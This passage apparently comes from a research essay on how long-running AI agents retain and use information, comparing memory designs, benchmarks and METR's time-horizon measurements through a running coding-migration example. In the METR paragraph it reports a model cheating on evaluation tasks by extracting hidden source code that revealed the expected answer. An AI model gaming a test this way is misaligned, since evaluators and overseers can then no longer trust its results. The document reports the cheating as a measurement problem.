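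In another ablation, Opus maintained the bank but wrote no reminders, and Sonnet saw the whole bank at every step. The success rate rose from 55.0% to 58.6%. Opus still chose what to record but no longer told Sonnet what to do next, so this smaller gain is probably better evidence than the headline result that Sonnet fails to use information in its context window.

Reminders sometimes helped even when the helper was no stronger than the acting agent, though the gains were small. Opus 4.6 improved by only two terminal tasks and seven conversations when another copy of Opus 4.6 reminded it. Wu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, to remind one with 122 billion parameters. The larger model then solved 41.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench instead of 37.6%, a gain of three tasks. But badly chosen reminders can be worse than none. Before training, the same helper had slightly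 reduced the larger model's score on a different set of terminal tasks.

These results make it likely that agents sometimes fail to use facts in their context windows, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An unknown part of Sonnet's headline gain of 6.8 to 8.3 points came from using a better model.

For premise 3, the experiment suggests that an ordinary context window is closer to Shang's blackboard than to a workspace. The memory agent adds some of what is missing by checking the current step against stored facts and putting the relevant one where the acting agent will see it. This resembles the specialist processes of a global workspace, although only one agent receives the message.

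### Larger windows and better training

Perhaps the problem is temporary, and models with larger context windows and better training will use whatever their windows contain. The narrowing position gap supports this view, as does the finding that reminders helped Opus less than Sonnet. The models in Meta's experiments are also dated. The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* notes that Opus 4.6 has had several updates since.

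Models also clearly use much of what their windows contain. Hoy and colleagues tested agents that had to replace their full history with a short memory of their own at every step. Success on Terminal-Bench fell from 58.4% to 40.4% for Opus 4.6 and from 42.7% to 31.5% for Sonnet 4.6, while Kimi K3 did about equally well either way. *AMA-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that many memory systems for agents do worse than giving the model the long context.

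Questions about whole books provide evidence on both sides. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had the entire book in the window with agents that searched it and kept notes. GLM-5.3, which has a million-token window, answered 74.3% of the questions correctly from the full book and 69.3% as an agent. The difference was much larger on one set of questions that required several steps of inference, where it scored 75.8% from the full book and 43.4% as an agent.

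GPT-5.5 scored only 56.7% with the full book in its context window, on a smaller sample of questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a far smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to search and take notes, and it scored 67.8% with no more than 20,000 tokens in its window at any time. A model that selects well with a small window can therefore beat one with a large window, though GPT-5.5 had no training for this particular task.

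Like most measurements of long-context ability, these book tests are limited because the question tells the model what to look for. The coding agent gets no such question about which files are off limits when the test fails at step 400. Progress on answering questions may not carry over to noticing that an old fact has become relevant. *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark in which a model builds web pages over a long conversation, provides some evidence of this difference. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped relatively well with long contexts but, like most of the models, still had trouble with forgetting.

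Training might also close this gap. Meta's small memory agent learned to decide when a reminder would help, and nothing in the transformer design prevents an acting agent from learning to remind itself. The evidence for a separate reminding process therefore applies only to existing systems, most of which newer models have replaced.

Larger context windows alone can't solve the problem, because tasks grow too. The longest book in Zhang and colleagues' tests has 2.5 million tokens, two and a half times what GLM-5.3's window can hold.

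## Summaries, notes and other memory outside the context window

When a task outgrows the context window, the harness has to leave out part of the history. The agent then works from a summary of that history, old records it can look up, or both. Existing designs differ mainly in who decides what to keep and in what triggers the retrieval of an omitted item.

Suppose the coding agent needs two facts at step 400. One is the developer's rule against changing `schema.sql`. The other is that the new library's migration command regenerates `schema.sql` every time it runs, which the agent read in the documentation at step 90 and had no particular reason to treat as important. Now a test fails, and the obvious fix is to run the migration command. The agent will see that this conflicts with the rule only if it has both facts at once.

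### Compaction

Compaction replaces the older history with a summary that every later call to the model includes, so the agent doesn't have to look anything up. But whatever the summary omits is usually lost for good. The inbox agent's summaries left out its rule in most sessions, even though it was an explicit instruction. The side effect of the migration command is probably even less likely to be kept, because a model writing the summary at step 250 would have to predict that this detail will matter at step 400.

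ACON (Minki Kang and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve summaries by optimising the summarising model's instructions. According to *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), ACON's summaries have named fields, such as hypotheses and open questions, and the agent can't recover the original messages.

Tests of ACON against full history give mixed results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks that span several applications. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 70.2% of the tasks with ACON and 43.5% with its full history. ACON made two other models worse, though: Qwen3.8-27B fell from 65.5% to 53.0% and Gemma-4-31B from 53.6% to 48.8%. The researchers had optimised ACON's instructions with Claude and reused them for the others, so what makes a good summary may depend on which model will read it. (Claude's score with full history is also oddly low next to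 Qwen's, so a weak baseline may account for some of its gain.)

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, found smaller gains with three different models. On LOCA-Bench, where the environment description can reach 256,000 tokens, ACON scored between 1 and 6 points higher than full history. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, ACON lowered Kimi-K3's accuracy from 49.2% to 38.6%.

### Folding finished work

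Compaction summarises whatever is old, while folding summarises work that the agent has finished. In Context-Folding, a method by Weiwei Sun and colleagues, the agent opens a branch for a subtask, works there, and folds the branch into a summary before returning to the main task (described in *Weighted Memory Tree*, Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton, 2026). If the migration agent read the documentation in a branch called "learn the new library", the summary would probably explain how to use the library and leave out the side effect.

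Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, use subgoals in much the same way. Their system, which dates from 2024, has the model state a subgoal before it acts. When the model judges that it has reached the subgoal, a summary replaces the individual steps. While the model works on subgoal $n$, its window holds

$$m_t=(g_0,s_0,\ldots,g_{n-1},s_{n-1},\,g_n,a_{n0},o_{n1},\ldots)$$

where each $g_i$ is a subgoal, $s_i$ is the summary of what came of it, and the $a$ and $o$ terms are the actions and observations for the current subgoal. The model can also call back the full steps of an earlier subgoal.

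With GPT-4 Turbo and a limit of 30 steps, HiAgent doubled the average success rate over five kinds of task, from 21% to 42%. Success rose from 10% to 60% for changing a simulated tyre and from 30% to 60% for arranging blocks, but stayed at 50% for moving objects between rooms. The rate for each kind of task is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each had no more than about 20 problems.

Much of the gain may have come from better planning. When the model set subgoals but kept its full history, its success rate was 30 points above the standard agent's. HiAgent, which also hides old steps, scored another 20 points higher. These gains total 50 points, which matches only the tyre task, so the comparison probably covers that task alone. Removing the model's ability to retrieve old steps lowered its success rate by 10 points.

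Newer models seem to benefit less. Luo and colleagues ran HiAgent with Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it scored 1.5 to 7.5 points higher than full history, but on LOCA-Bench it scored 17 to 20 points lower with all three models. They suggest that models with strong long-context abilities gain less from a tidier history, so the loss of information can outweigh the benefit.

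The experiments by Dao and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of memory, because they varied only the memory system and kept the model, tools, instructions and step limits the same. Qwen3-8B answered 9.5% of 127 research questions with no memory of its earlier steps and 20.5% with its full history. It answered 15.8% with a tree of tasks and subtasks containing unranked records, and 33.9% with the complete Weighted Memory Tree. The complete system also did best with two other small models. Organising the history is therefore not enough by itself, at least for models of this size. Dao and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may be better at ignoring irrelevant history.

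The complete system gives each record a score between 0 and 1. Records of successful actions start at 0.75 and records of failed ones at 0.30. When the selector considers a record for the window and passes it over, the record's score falls, and it falls faster after several misses in a row. The path from the user's request to the current subtask always stays in the window, so the rule about `schema.sql` is safe. The side effect doesn't have this protection, and its score may have been falling for 300 steps before the one step where it matters, so a low score from disuse is poor evidence that the agent won't need it.

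### Notes before a fresh start

An agent can also write its own notes and then clear the conversation. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents CORAL, a system that gives the agent two tools for this. The first records the plan, the agent's progress through it, and facts the agent has verified. The second clears the conversation and restarts the agent with only the system prompt, the user's question and the notes.

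After each restart, the agent still has the developer's rule if the rule was part of the original request, but it has a record of the side effect only if it wrote one at step 90 or soon after, before it had any obvious reason to.

Zhu and colleagues tested CORAL on 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with eight attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 60.2% to 65.0% when prompted to use the tools, while Qwen3-8B barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.4%. After training, Qwen3-8B reached 42.8%. But it was trained partly on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, which also showed it how to search, so better note-taking may explain only part of the increase.

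Notes can deteriorate as the agent revises them. *AMBER* (2026) gives examples of web agents that recorded something correctly and later lost it when they rewrote their memory. Its own agent only adds entries. This worked over the task lengths in the experiments, but the notes grow with every step, so a much longer run may need a way to select or merge entries.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with lessons that agents carry from one task to another. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems it had built its notes from. Forbidding it to rewrite old notes raised its score by 6.8 points. Also hiding the old notes while it wrote new ones raised it by 26.8. Errors in early notes had apparently spread into later ones even when the agent didn't rewrite the early notes.

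### Looking things up

All these losses come from deciding too early what to keep. The alternative is to keep everything outside the window and search it. MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the usual starting point for this approach. It borrows from computer operating systems, which move data between a small, fast memory and a large, slow one. The context window serves as the small memory.

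ACM, built by Li, Ming and colleagues, combines this with compaction. The agent chooses when to summarise its history, and the harness saves the original messages to disk under an identifier. To recover a detail, the agent gives the identifier and a question, and a model reads the saved messages and answers. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research, Qwen3.5-9B answered 63.5% of the questions correctly with these tools, 61.4% with ACON and 57.0% with its plain history. Training the model in when to use the tools raised the score with them from 63.5% to 72.7%.

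ACM keeps everything on disk, but an agent has to suspect that a fact matters before it can query for it. To recover the side effect at step 400, the agent would have to ask something like "Does the migration command change any files?" An agent that thinks to ask this has already seen most of the problem. It might ask out of caution if the rule is still in its context window, but if it has lost both the rule and the side effect, it has nothing to prompt the question.

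Capable models don't reliably look up stored information. Li, Ming and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same tools, and it made almost no calls to either. They take this as a sign that even strong models lack the initiative to manage their own context without training. But they note that a strong model can solve many of the tasks without managing its context, so GPT-5.5 may often have had no need to look anything up.

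Software can search on the agent's behalf at every step, using the current situation as the query. A simple version of this did badly in the *CarryOn* experiments, where it gave the model its latest interaction and the four earlier ones whose text was most similar to the current situation. With Claude Sonnet 5, this method completed 11.9% of the AppWorld tasks. Keeping only the last five interactions completed 42.9%, close to the 43.5% for full history, and beat the similarity search in all nine combinations of three benchmarks and three models. Both methods supplied five interactions, so the difference in results came from which ones they selected. Similar wording appears to be a poor guide to what an agent needs next, and the search may also have left out recent steps that the agent needed to keep track of its progress.

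An agent may retrieve the right information and still not use it. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct value was among the retrieved records in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. Better retrieval hardly changed this. When a task involved several relevant facts, agents with a complete transcript also ignored up to half of them.

### Learning which records to bring back

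CarryOn tries to improve the match. It divides old observations into small pieces, such as single contact records, and a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters scores every piece at every step. The score depends on the task and the latest observation, so the agent doesn't have to request pieces itself. The model was trained on data from successful runs that recorded which earlier pieces the agent later used. The highest-scoring pieces fill a fixed budget of about 16,000 characters, and the harness temporarily adds any other piece the agent will probably need for its next action.

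The agent also keeps a short statement of what it has done, what remains and what comes next. This statement always stays in the window and is limited to 128 words and punctuation marks. In one run, the agent found its coworkers' records at step 9, and the selector supplied them at step 33, when the agent had to pay those coworkers.

In the migration task, this design always includes the task description in the query. Because the description names `schema.sql`, the selector may favour a record from step 90 that mentions the same file, even if the failing test doesn't mention it. Keeping a rule permanently in view can therefore help the system find other facts that bear on it.

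CarryOn succeeded in 75.7% of tasks on average across the three benchmarks and three models, compared with 62.4% for full history and 69.0% for the best competing method. The ablations on AppWorld with Claude Sonnet 5 are more informative because they change one part of the memory at a time.

- The complete system solved 134 of 168 tasks.
- When the most recent pieces replaced the learned selection, it solved 128.
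- Without the short statement of progress, it solved 111.

Removing fewer than 130 words of permanent text did much more damage than replacing the trained selector with a recency rule. The selector's value is fairly uncertain because each version ran only once. With the same selector, changing the statement's size limit varied the result between 130 and 134, which is most of the difference the selector made.

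### A written belief state

An agent can also choose actions from a written belief state instead of its history. In PoS, a system built by Luo and colleagues, the agent maintains this belief state as a structured text with four parts: what it believes about the world, the goal, what it still needs to find out, and what it still needs to achieve. The first part lists entities, their states and the relations among them, each with a level of confidence and its source.

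PoS is the design most likely to connect the two facts in the migration task. When the agent reads the documentation at step 90, it has to update a text that may already list `schema.sql` as a file that must not change. The new fact, that the migration command regenerates `schema.sql`, relates two entities, one of which matters to the goal. The agent could make the connection then, instead of having to think of the right question 310 steps later. But the text is supposed to contain only what can affect the task, so the agent still has to recognise at step 90 that the new fact is relevant. The text is also only a rough approximation of a true belief state.

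The agent writes its own beliefs, so it can write false ones. After every update, a checking process looks for contradictions within the text and between the text and the evidence, and the agent then revises the text. A second mechanism checks for periods in which the agent keeps acting but the same needs remain unmet. It then adds a constraint to the next action, such as breaking a repeated cycle or producing new evidence.

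PoS scored higher than full history, ACON, HiAgent and two other systems on all four benchmarks with all three models. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it correctly diagnosed 38.8% of 103 software failures, against 24.3% with full history. On LOCA-Bench tasks with 256,000 tokens of material, it scored 11 to 16 points higher than the best alternative.

The ablations suggest that the written beliefs explain only part of PoS's advantage. Without the consistency check, PoS was about level with or slightly below full history on LOCA-Bench: 44.6% against 43.6% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 67.4% against 69.7% for Kimi-K3, and 62.7% against 62.9% for GLM-5.3. It kept most of its advantage on the software failures. PoS also used 5.06 times as many tokens as full history on that benchmark, nearly all of them to write and check beliefs. Some of its advantage might therefore come from extra thinking about the task, which a full-history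 agent could do too.

### Agents that share only messages

A harness can also divide the work among several agents, each with its own context window. One agent might talk to the developer and coordinate the others, while a second reads documentation and a third fixes tests. No single window has to hold the whole history, but each agent has only the information it has read itself or received from the others.

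In the migration task, the coordinator knows the rule and the documentation reader knows the side effect. The agent that fixes tests knows neither unless a message mentions it. If the coordinator sends only "make the failing test pass", that agent will run the migration command. An agent has to know what to ask for when it retrieves information and what to include when it sends a message. The uncertainty behind premise 3 affects both, because nobody knew at step 90 which agent would need the documentation reader's fact.

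The harness could copy the rule into every message, effectively broadcasting it. Shang's Global Workspace Agents and Meta's memory agent partly do this, since a shared state or a dedicated helper supplies information that the recipient didn't request. LongHorizon-Harness, one of the systems compared by Luo and colleagues, divides a task into managing, executing and auditing, and keeps a shared, audited record of requirements and facts. On LOCA-Bench it beat full history by 9.0 points with Qwen3.7-Plus and 1.5 with GLM-5.3, but trailed it by 2.1 with Kimi-K3. These results provide little evidence about the effect of the record alone, because the system also changes how the agent works.

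### Availability or storage

| Design | What it keeps | Who can read it | What brings an item back | What it can lose | Global availability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | A summary of older history | Every later call | Nothing needed | Whatever the summary omits | Yes, for the summary |
| Folding | A summary of each finished subtask, sometimes with the full steps on disk | Every later call that includes the summary | A return to the subtask, if the steps are on disk | Details that seemed minor within the subtask | Summaries only; the steps are in storage |
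| Subgoal memory (HiAgent) | Past subgoals with summaries, and all current steps | Every later call | The model asks for an old subgoal | Details that the model never asks for | Summaries only; the steps are in storage |
| Notes and reset (CORAL) | The request, a plan and verified facts | Every later call | Nothing needed | Whatever the agent didn't write down | Yes, for the notes |
| Retrieval (MemGPT, ACM) | Original records outside the window | The call that receives the result | A query | Nothing from the store, but items may stay unread | No, mainly storage |
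| Learned retention (CarryOn) | A short statement of progress and the original records | Every later call for the statement; selected calls for records | A score at every step | Access to records that the selector underrates | Yes for the statement, partly for records |
| Written belief (PoS) | Current beliefs, the goal and unmet needs | Every later choice of action | Nothing needed | Facts that seemed irrelevant | Yes, for the beliefs |
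| Separate agents | A private history for each agent | Its owner, and others through messages | A message | Whatever the sender leaves out | No, unless everyone receives it |

These judgements depend on whether an item would be in the model's context window at a decision that nobody had connected with it. This test is stricter than whether some call to the model *could* read the item, since a searchable store would easily pass that one. Only text that stays in the window passes the stricter test, and the model may still fail to use it.

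By this test, no design makes everything globally available. Compaction, notes and written beliefs make a small amount of text globally available, and someone has to choose that text in advance. The problem in premise 3 then arises when the text is written instead of when it is read. Whether that makes the problem easier depends on the fact. The developer's rule is plainly a constraint from the start, so any sensible note-taker would keep it, but the side effect matters only in combination with the rule.

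The *CarryOn* ablations fit the narrower version of premise 3, that only a few goals and constraints need to be globally available. But they are evidence about present systems, and the permanent text in that experiment recorded the agent's progress, not its constraints.

### When memory is worse than none

A stored fact can also do harm if it goes out of date. Suppose the developer writes at step 250 that the other team no longer reads `schema.sql`. An agent that retrieves only the original rule will avoid the simplest fix for no reason.

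Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, measured how much outdated memories can harm an agent's performance. In each of 50 simulated runs, an agent faced 160 tasks and chose a tool for each. Its memory recorded which tools had worked. At some point the correct choices changed without warning. While they were fully reversed, the agent succeeded in 21.0% of tasks with a memory that kept every record active, and in 30.9% with no memory. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with real files and software tools, the figures were 20.3% and 29.8%.

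A simple condition explains when this happens. Suppose the memory puts an outdated value in front of the agent with probability $\xi$, and the agent follows it with probability $\eta$. The outdated value then adds errors at a rate of at least $\xi\eta$. If $b$ is the benefit of the facts that are still true, memory does more harm than good when

$$\xi\eta>b$$

If an agent's memory supplies an outdated value in 60% of decisions and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the other facts in memory have to raise the success rate by more than 30 percentage points to make the memory worth having.

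Replacing old records with new ones didn't help in the tool experiment. That version also scored 21.0%, because it replaced a record only after a new success, and an agent that keeps following the old record rarely succeeds. TEPA withdraws a record once it has failed often enough, but keeps it in an archive. TEPA succeeded in 95.0% of tasks during the reversal. Erasing the memory after failures gave a success rate of 79.6%.

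Fixed rules, not a language model, made the choices in these runs, so the experiment shows how outdated records can mislead an agent but not how often they mislead a real one. The benchmark's labels also made it easy for TEPA to tell which records were about the same thing. In another test, TEPA's accuracy was 4% on questions that required several linked facts.

Outdated memory can make language models perform worse too. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to reach a goal on a map with deadly holes, and its memory had some of the holes in the wrong places. When it trusted this memory, it reached the goal in 14.4% of attempts and died in 74.4%. Without any memory, it reached the goal in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. GPT-4o is now an old model. Checking each remembered item before use made memory safer for all four models in the study, but the Claude and Qwen models were still about as safe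 or safer with no memory.

A model can rely on outdated information even when the whole history is in its context window. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), Qwen-3.5-9B chose an outdated value in 61–66% of cases, whether it had the full context or one of three external memory systems. Both the old and new values were recorded, and the model had to work out which was current.

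Agents can also show a version of goal neglect when they use stored memories. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly invalidated an old memory. Models that recognised the memory as outdated did not always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old fact was still true. An agent might therefore correctly report that the developer had lifted the rule, but still follow it when planning the rest of the migration.

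## Tests of whether a system uses information across a long horizon

Much of the evidence about long-running agents consists of success rates on long tasks. Success rates alone don't distinguish an agent that carried a rule forward and used it from one that lost the rule but never needed it.

### Why finishing a long task is weak evidence of memory

A task can take thousands of steps and need very little memory, either because it splits into short, independent pieces or because the information the agent needs is in view when it needs it. An agent that has to rename a function in 400 unrelated files can forget each file after saving it, provided it can tell which ones are left. If the developer had written a warning at the top of `schema.sql`, the agent would see it on opening the file at step 400 and could comply without remembering the previous 399 steps. Similarly, an agent in the T-maze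 doesn't need to remember the cue if it stays in view.

Both possibilities complicate the best-known measure of progress on long tasks, the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published since 2025. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where "length" means how long a skilled person takes. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

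$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the probability is one half.

The estimates have risen quickly and become less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

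In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat. They detected cheating more often than with any other public model they had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Cheating in this way turns a long task into a short one, so success is even weaker evidence of what information the model carried forward.

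In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. When models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

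These figures describe how hard tasks are for people, not how long a model retains information. Models usually finish a task with a 12-hour horizon several times faster than people do, and in fewer actions. METR doesn't treat a set of separate short problems as one long task, so it counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. This requires information from earlier steps, but much of it may be visible in the agent's own edits and test logs. The time-horizon measurements don't separate what the agent remembered from what it could see.

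The tasks also leave out some situations in which memory matters a lot. They are self-contained so that a newcomer can do them, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a codebase. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of the tasks are "punishing", so an agent that forgets a constraint can often try again. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A greater need for remembered context could explain part of that gap, but so could other differences, such as unclear goals or stricter reviewers.

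### Why failing a long task is weak evidence of forgetting

Long tasks also fail because small errors add up. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a flawless run of $n$ steps is $p^n$, which falls to $s$ at

$$n=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to half after 69 steps. With 99.9%, it takes 693. Over the 400 steps of the migration, an agent with 99% accuracy would have a 1.8% chance of making no mistakes, and one with 99.9% would have a 67% chance. This calculation doesn't involve memory, so an agent with a perfect record of its past actions would still fail this often if its steps were this unreliable. Raising its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would let it work ten times as long with the same memory.

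Real agents don't satisfy either assumption. They correct some of their mistakes, and an agent with 99% accuracy that repairs nine out of ten errors does about as well as one with 99.9% accuracy that repairs none. Their errors also depend on the task. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips explained the failures, tasks of similar length should all have intermediate success rates. With six runs per task and a 50% chance of success on each, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, compared with the roughly two-thirds that METR found.

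So most of these failures depended on the particular task. The model may have consistently lost a piece of early information or lacked a skill the task required, and the success rate would be the same either way.

### Giving the model the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ruled out bad planning and missing knowledge as alternative explanations for errors. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the word supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, only execution could go wrong.

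The five largest of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result. Instead, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

A model might become less accurate because its context gets longer, whatever the context contains, or because it sees its own earlier errors. To separate these two causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

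Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct but got worse when it contained errors, so the errors rather than the length lowered their accuracy.

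This decline happened because the old material had too much influence, although it looks like forgetting from the model's outputs alone. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up the numbers for 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now more than a year old. The task is also a poor guide to planning, because the researchers did the planning and a model could in theory add many of the numbers in parallel. The study is probably most useful to memory research for its method of editing an agent's history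 and seeing what changes.

### Labelling the causes of failure

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues tried to identify the causes of failure from the records of failed runs. They took web and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had always solved in a baseline run and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They also tested agents on databases and a pair of simulated robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven categories.

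Success rates stayed fairly high when tasks were made slightly longer, then dropped sharply. With the robot arms, the GPT model's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. But the model received the positions of all the objects at the start and wrote its whole plan before anything moved. It had no earlier observations to remember, so performance can collapse as the horizon grows without any forgetting during a run.

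Planning errors were the most common category, with 64.9% of the GPT model's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% and 2.2%. Another 32.5% of Claude's failures involved the environment, for example when the agent didn't notice that a command had failed. (The paper's text names the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but the caption to a chart of the same failures names GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

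Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as the horizon grows. Their counts support this better for planning than for memory. Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together made up 20.8% of the GPT model's failures and only 6.6% of Claude's. These figures combine all task lengths, so they can't show whether the mix of failures changes as tasks get longer.

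The categories roughly separate losing access to information from failing to use it. Under "memory limitation", information has dropped out of the context, while the paper's examples of "catastrophic forgetting" mostly involve information that the agent still has but ignores. In one example, similar to the case of the protected file, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments schema, and a later clean-up step proposes dropping an index on the payments tables. Someone reading the log can see that the rule was available and that the agent proposed to break it, but can't tell whether the agent overlooked the rule or gave more weight to tidying up.

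Two of the paper's example traces show how hard such judgements are. In both, a web agent reads that a cancelled order cost $365.42, then goes to the video games page instead of reporting the amount. The researchers attribute one failure to working memory no longer holding the observation, and the other to an accumulation of earlier errors.

The researchers checked the labels on samples of 40 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the language model and one expert. The labels are therefore reasonably consistent, but this doesn't establish that they identify causes. If the migration agent lost the rule at step 10 and chose the wrong design at step 20, someone reading the run might reasonably record a planning error. Memory could therefore contribute to more failures than the labels suggest. To test this, researchers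 would have to restore the lost information and run the agent again.

### Changing one early fact

To test whether the migration agent uses the rule about `schema.sql` at step 400, researchers can have the developer protect `schema.sql` in half of the runs and use the same words to protect a file the task never touches in the other half. The same one-line edit to `schema.sql` is a tempting fix in both conditions. If the agent makes that edit equally often in both, the rule made no difference to that decision, however well the agent did overall. Leaving the rule out of half the runs would be a weaker comparison, since any prohibition might make an agent more cautious.

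To isolate the late decision, researchers can replay the same recorded steps 2 to 399 in both versions and let the agent choose only at step 400. This resembles the edited histories that Sinha and colleagues used. To detect planning, researchers have to let the agent run freely, because the rule should already affect its choice of design at step 20. They could also change the distant consequence instead of the rule, so that neither design would ever force a schema change. An agent that had rejected one design because it would force such a change should then stop avoiding it.

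The delay has to vary separately from the difficulty. The longer tasks in the April study also contained more subtasks, which gave the agent more chances to fail. A cleaner experiment would state the rule 10, 100 or 400 steps before the same failing test, with routine work in between. Some runs should fill the gap with a few long documents and others with many short actions, because the number of tokens and the number of steps may have different effects.

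Researchers should test recall separately from action. They can copy the run just before step 400, ask one copy which files are off limits, and let the other continue without the question. Using one copy for both would spoil the test, because the question would remind the agent of the rule. If the first copy states the rule and the second breaks it, the agent shows something like goal neglect. If the second copy obeys the rule but the first can't state it, something other than recall may be protecting the file, such as a read-only flag.

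The rule could reach step 400 through the original message, a summary, a notes file, a search tool or a mark in the environment. Researchers can disable one channel at a time to find out which ones the agent depends on, much as J-space ablation does inside a model. But if both the summary and the notes contain the rule, disabling either one may change nothing even if the agent uses one or both, so researchers also have to disable channels in combination. They also need a control task that doesn't involve the rule, because an agent without its notes may do worse for reasons unrelated to the rule.

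This kind of test also bears on the problem of measuring how much of an agent's long-horizon ability comes from the model and how much from the harness, which Chen and colleagues list as unresolved. If success depends on a harness check that blocks writes to `schema.sql`, a better score does not measure the model's memory.

### A worked example

The percentages in this example are invented. Researchers run the migration agent under three conditions that differ only in when it receives the rule.

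| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The agent never receives the rule | 50% |
| The agent receives the rule at the start | 62% |
| The agent receives the rule at the start and again just before the decision | 94% |

If $N$, $E$ and $R$ are the success rates with no rule, an early rule and a repeated rule, the share of the possible gain that the agent obtains is

$$\frac{E-N}{R-N}=\frac{62-50}{94-50}=\frac{12}{44}\approx 27\%$$

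The agent succeeded in 62% of runs, compared with 50% when it never received the rule and 94% when it was reminded of it. It therefore gained only 12 of a possible 44 points, so the 62% success rate doesn't show that it usually remembers the rule. The 6% of runs that fail despite the reminder probably have causes that better memory wouldn't fix. If the reminder had raised success only to 64%, the same 62% would represent 12 of 14 possible points, or 86%, and better memory could add little.

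The calculation needs many runs. With 200 per condition, the standard error of the 12-point gain is about 4.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 22 points. Even if the 44 points were exact, the agent's share could be from about 5% to 49%. With 1,000 runs per condition, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. The reminder must repeat only the fact, since any added advice would raise $R$ and make the agent's memory look worse than it is.

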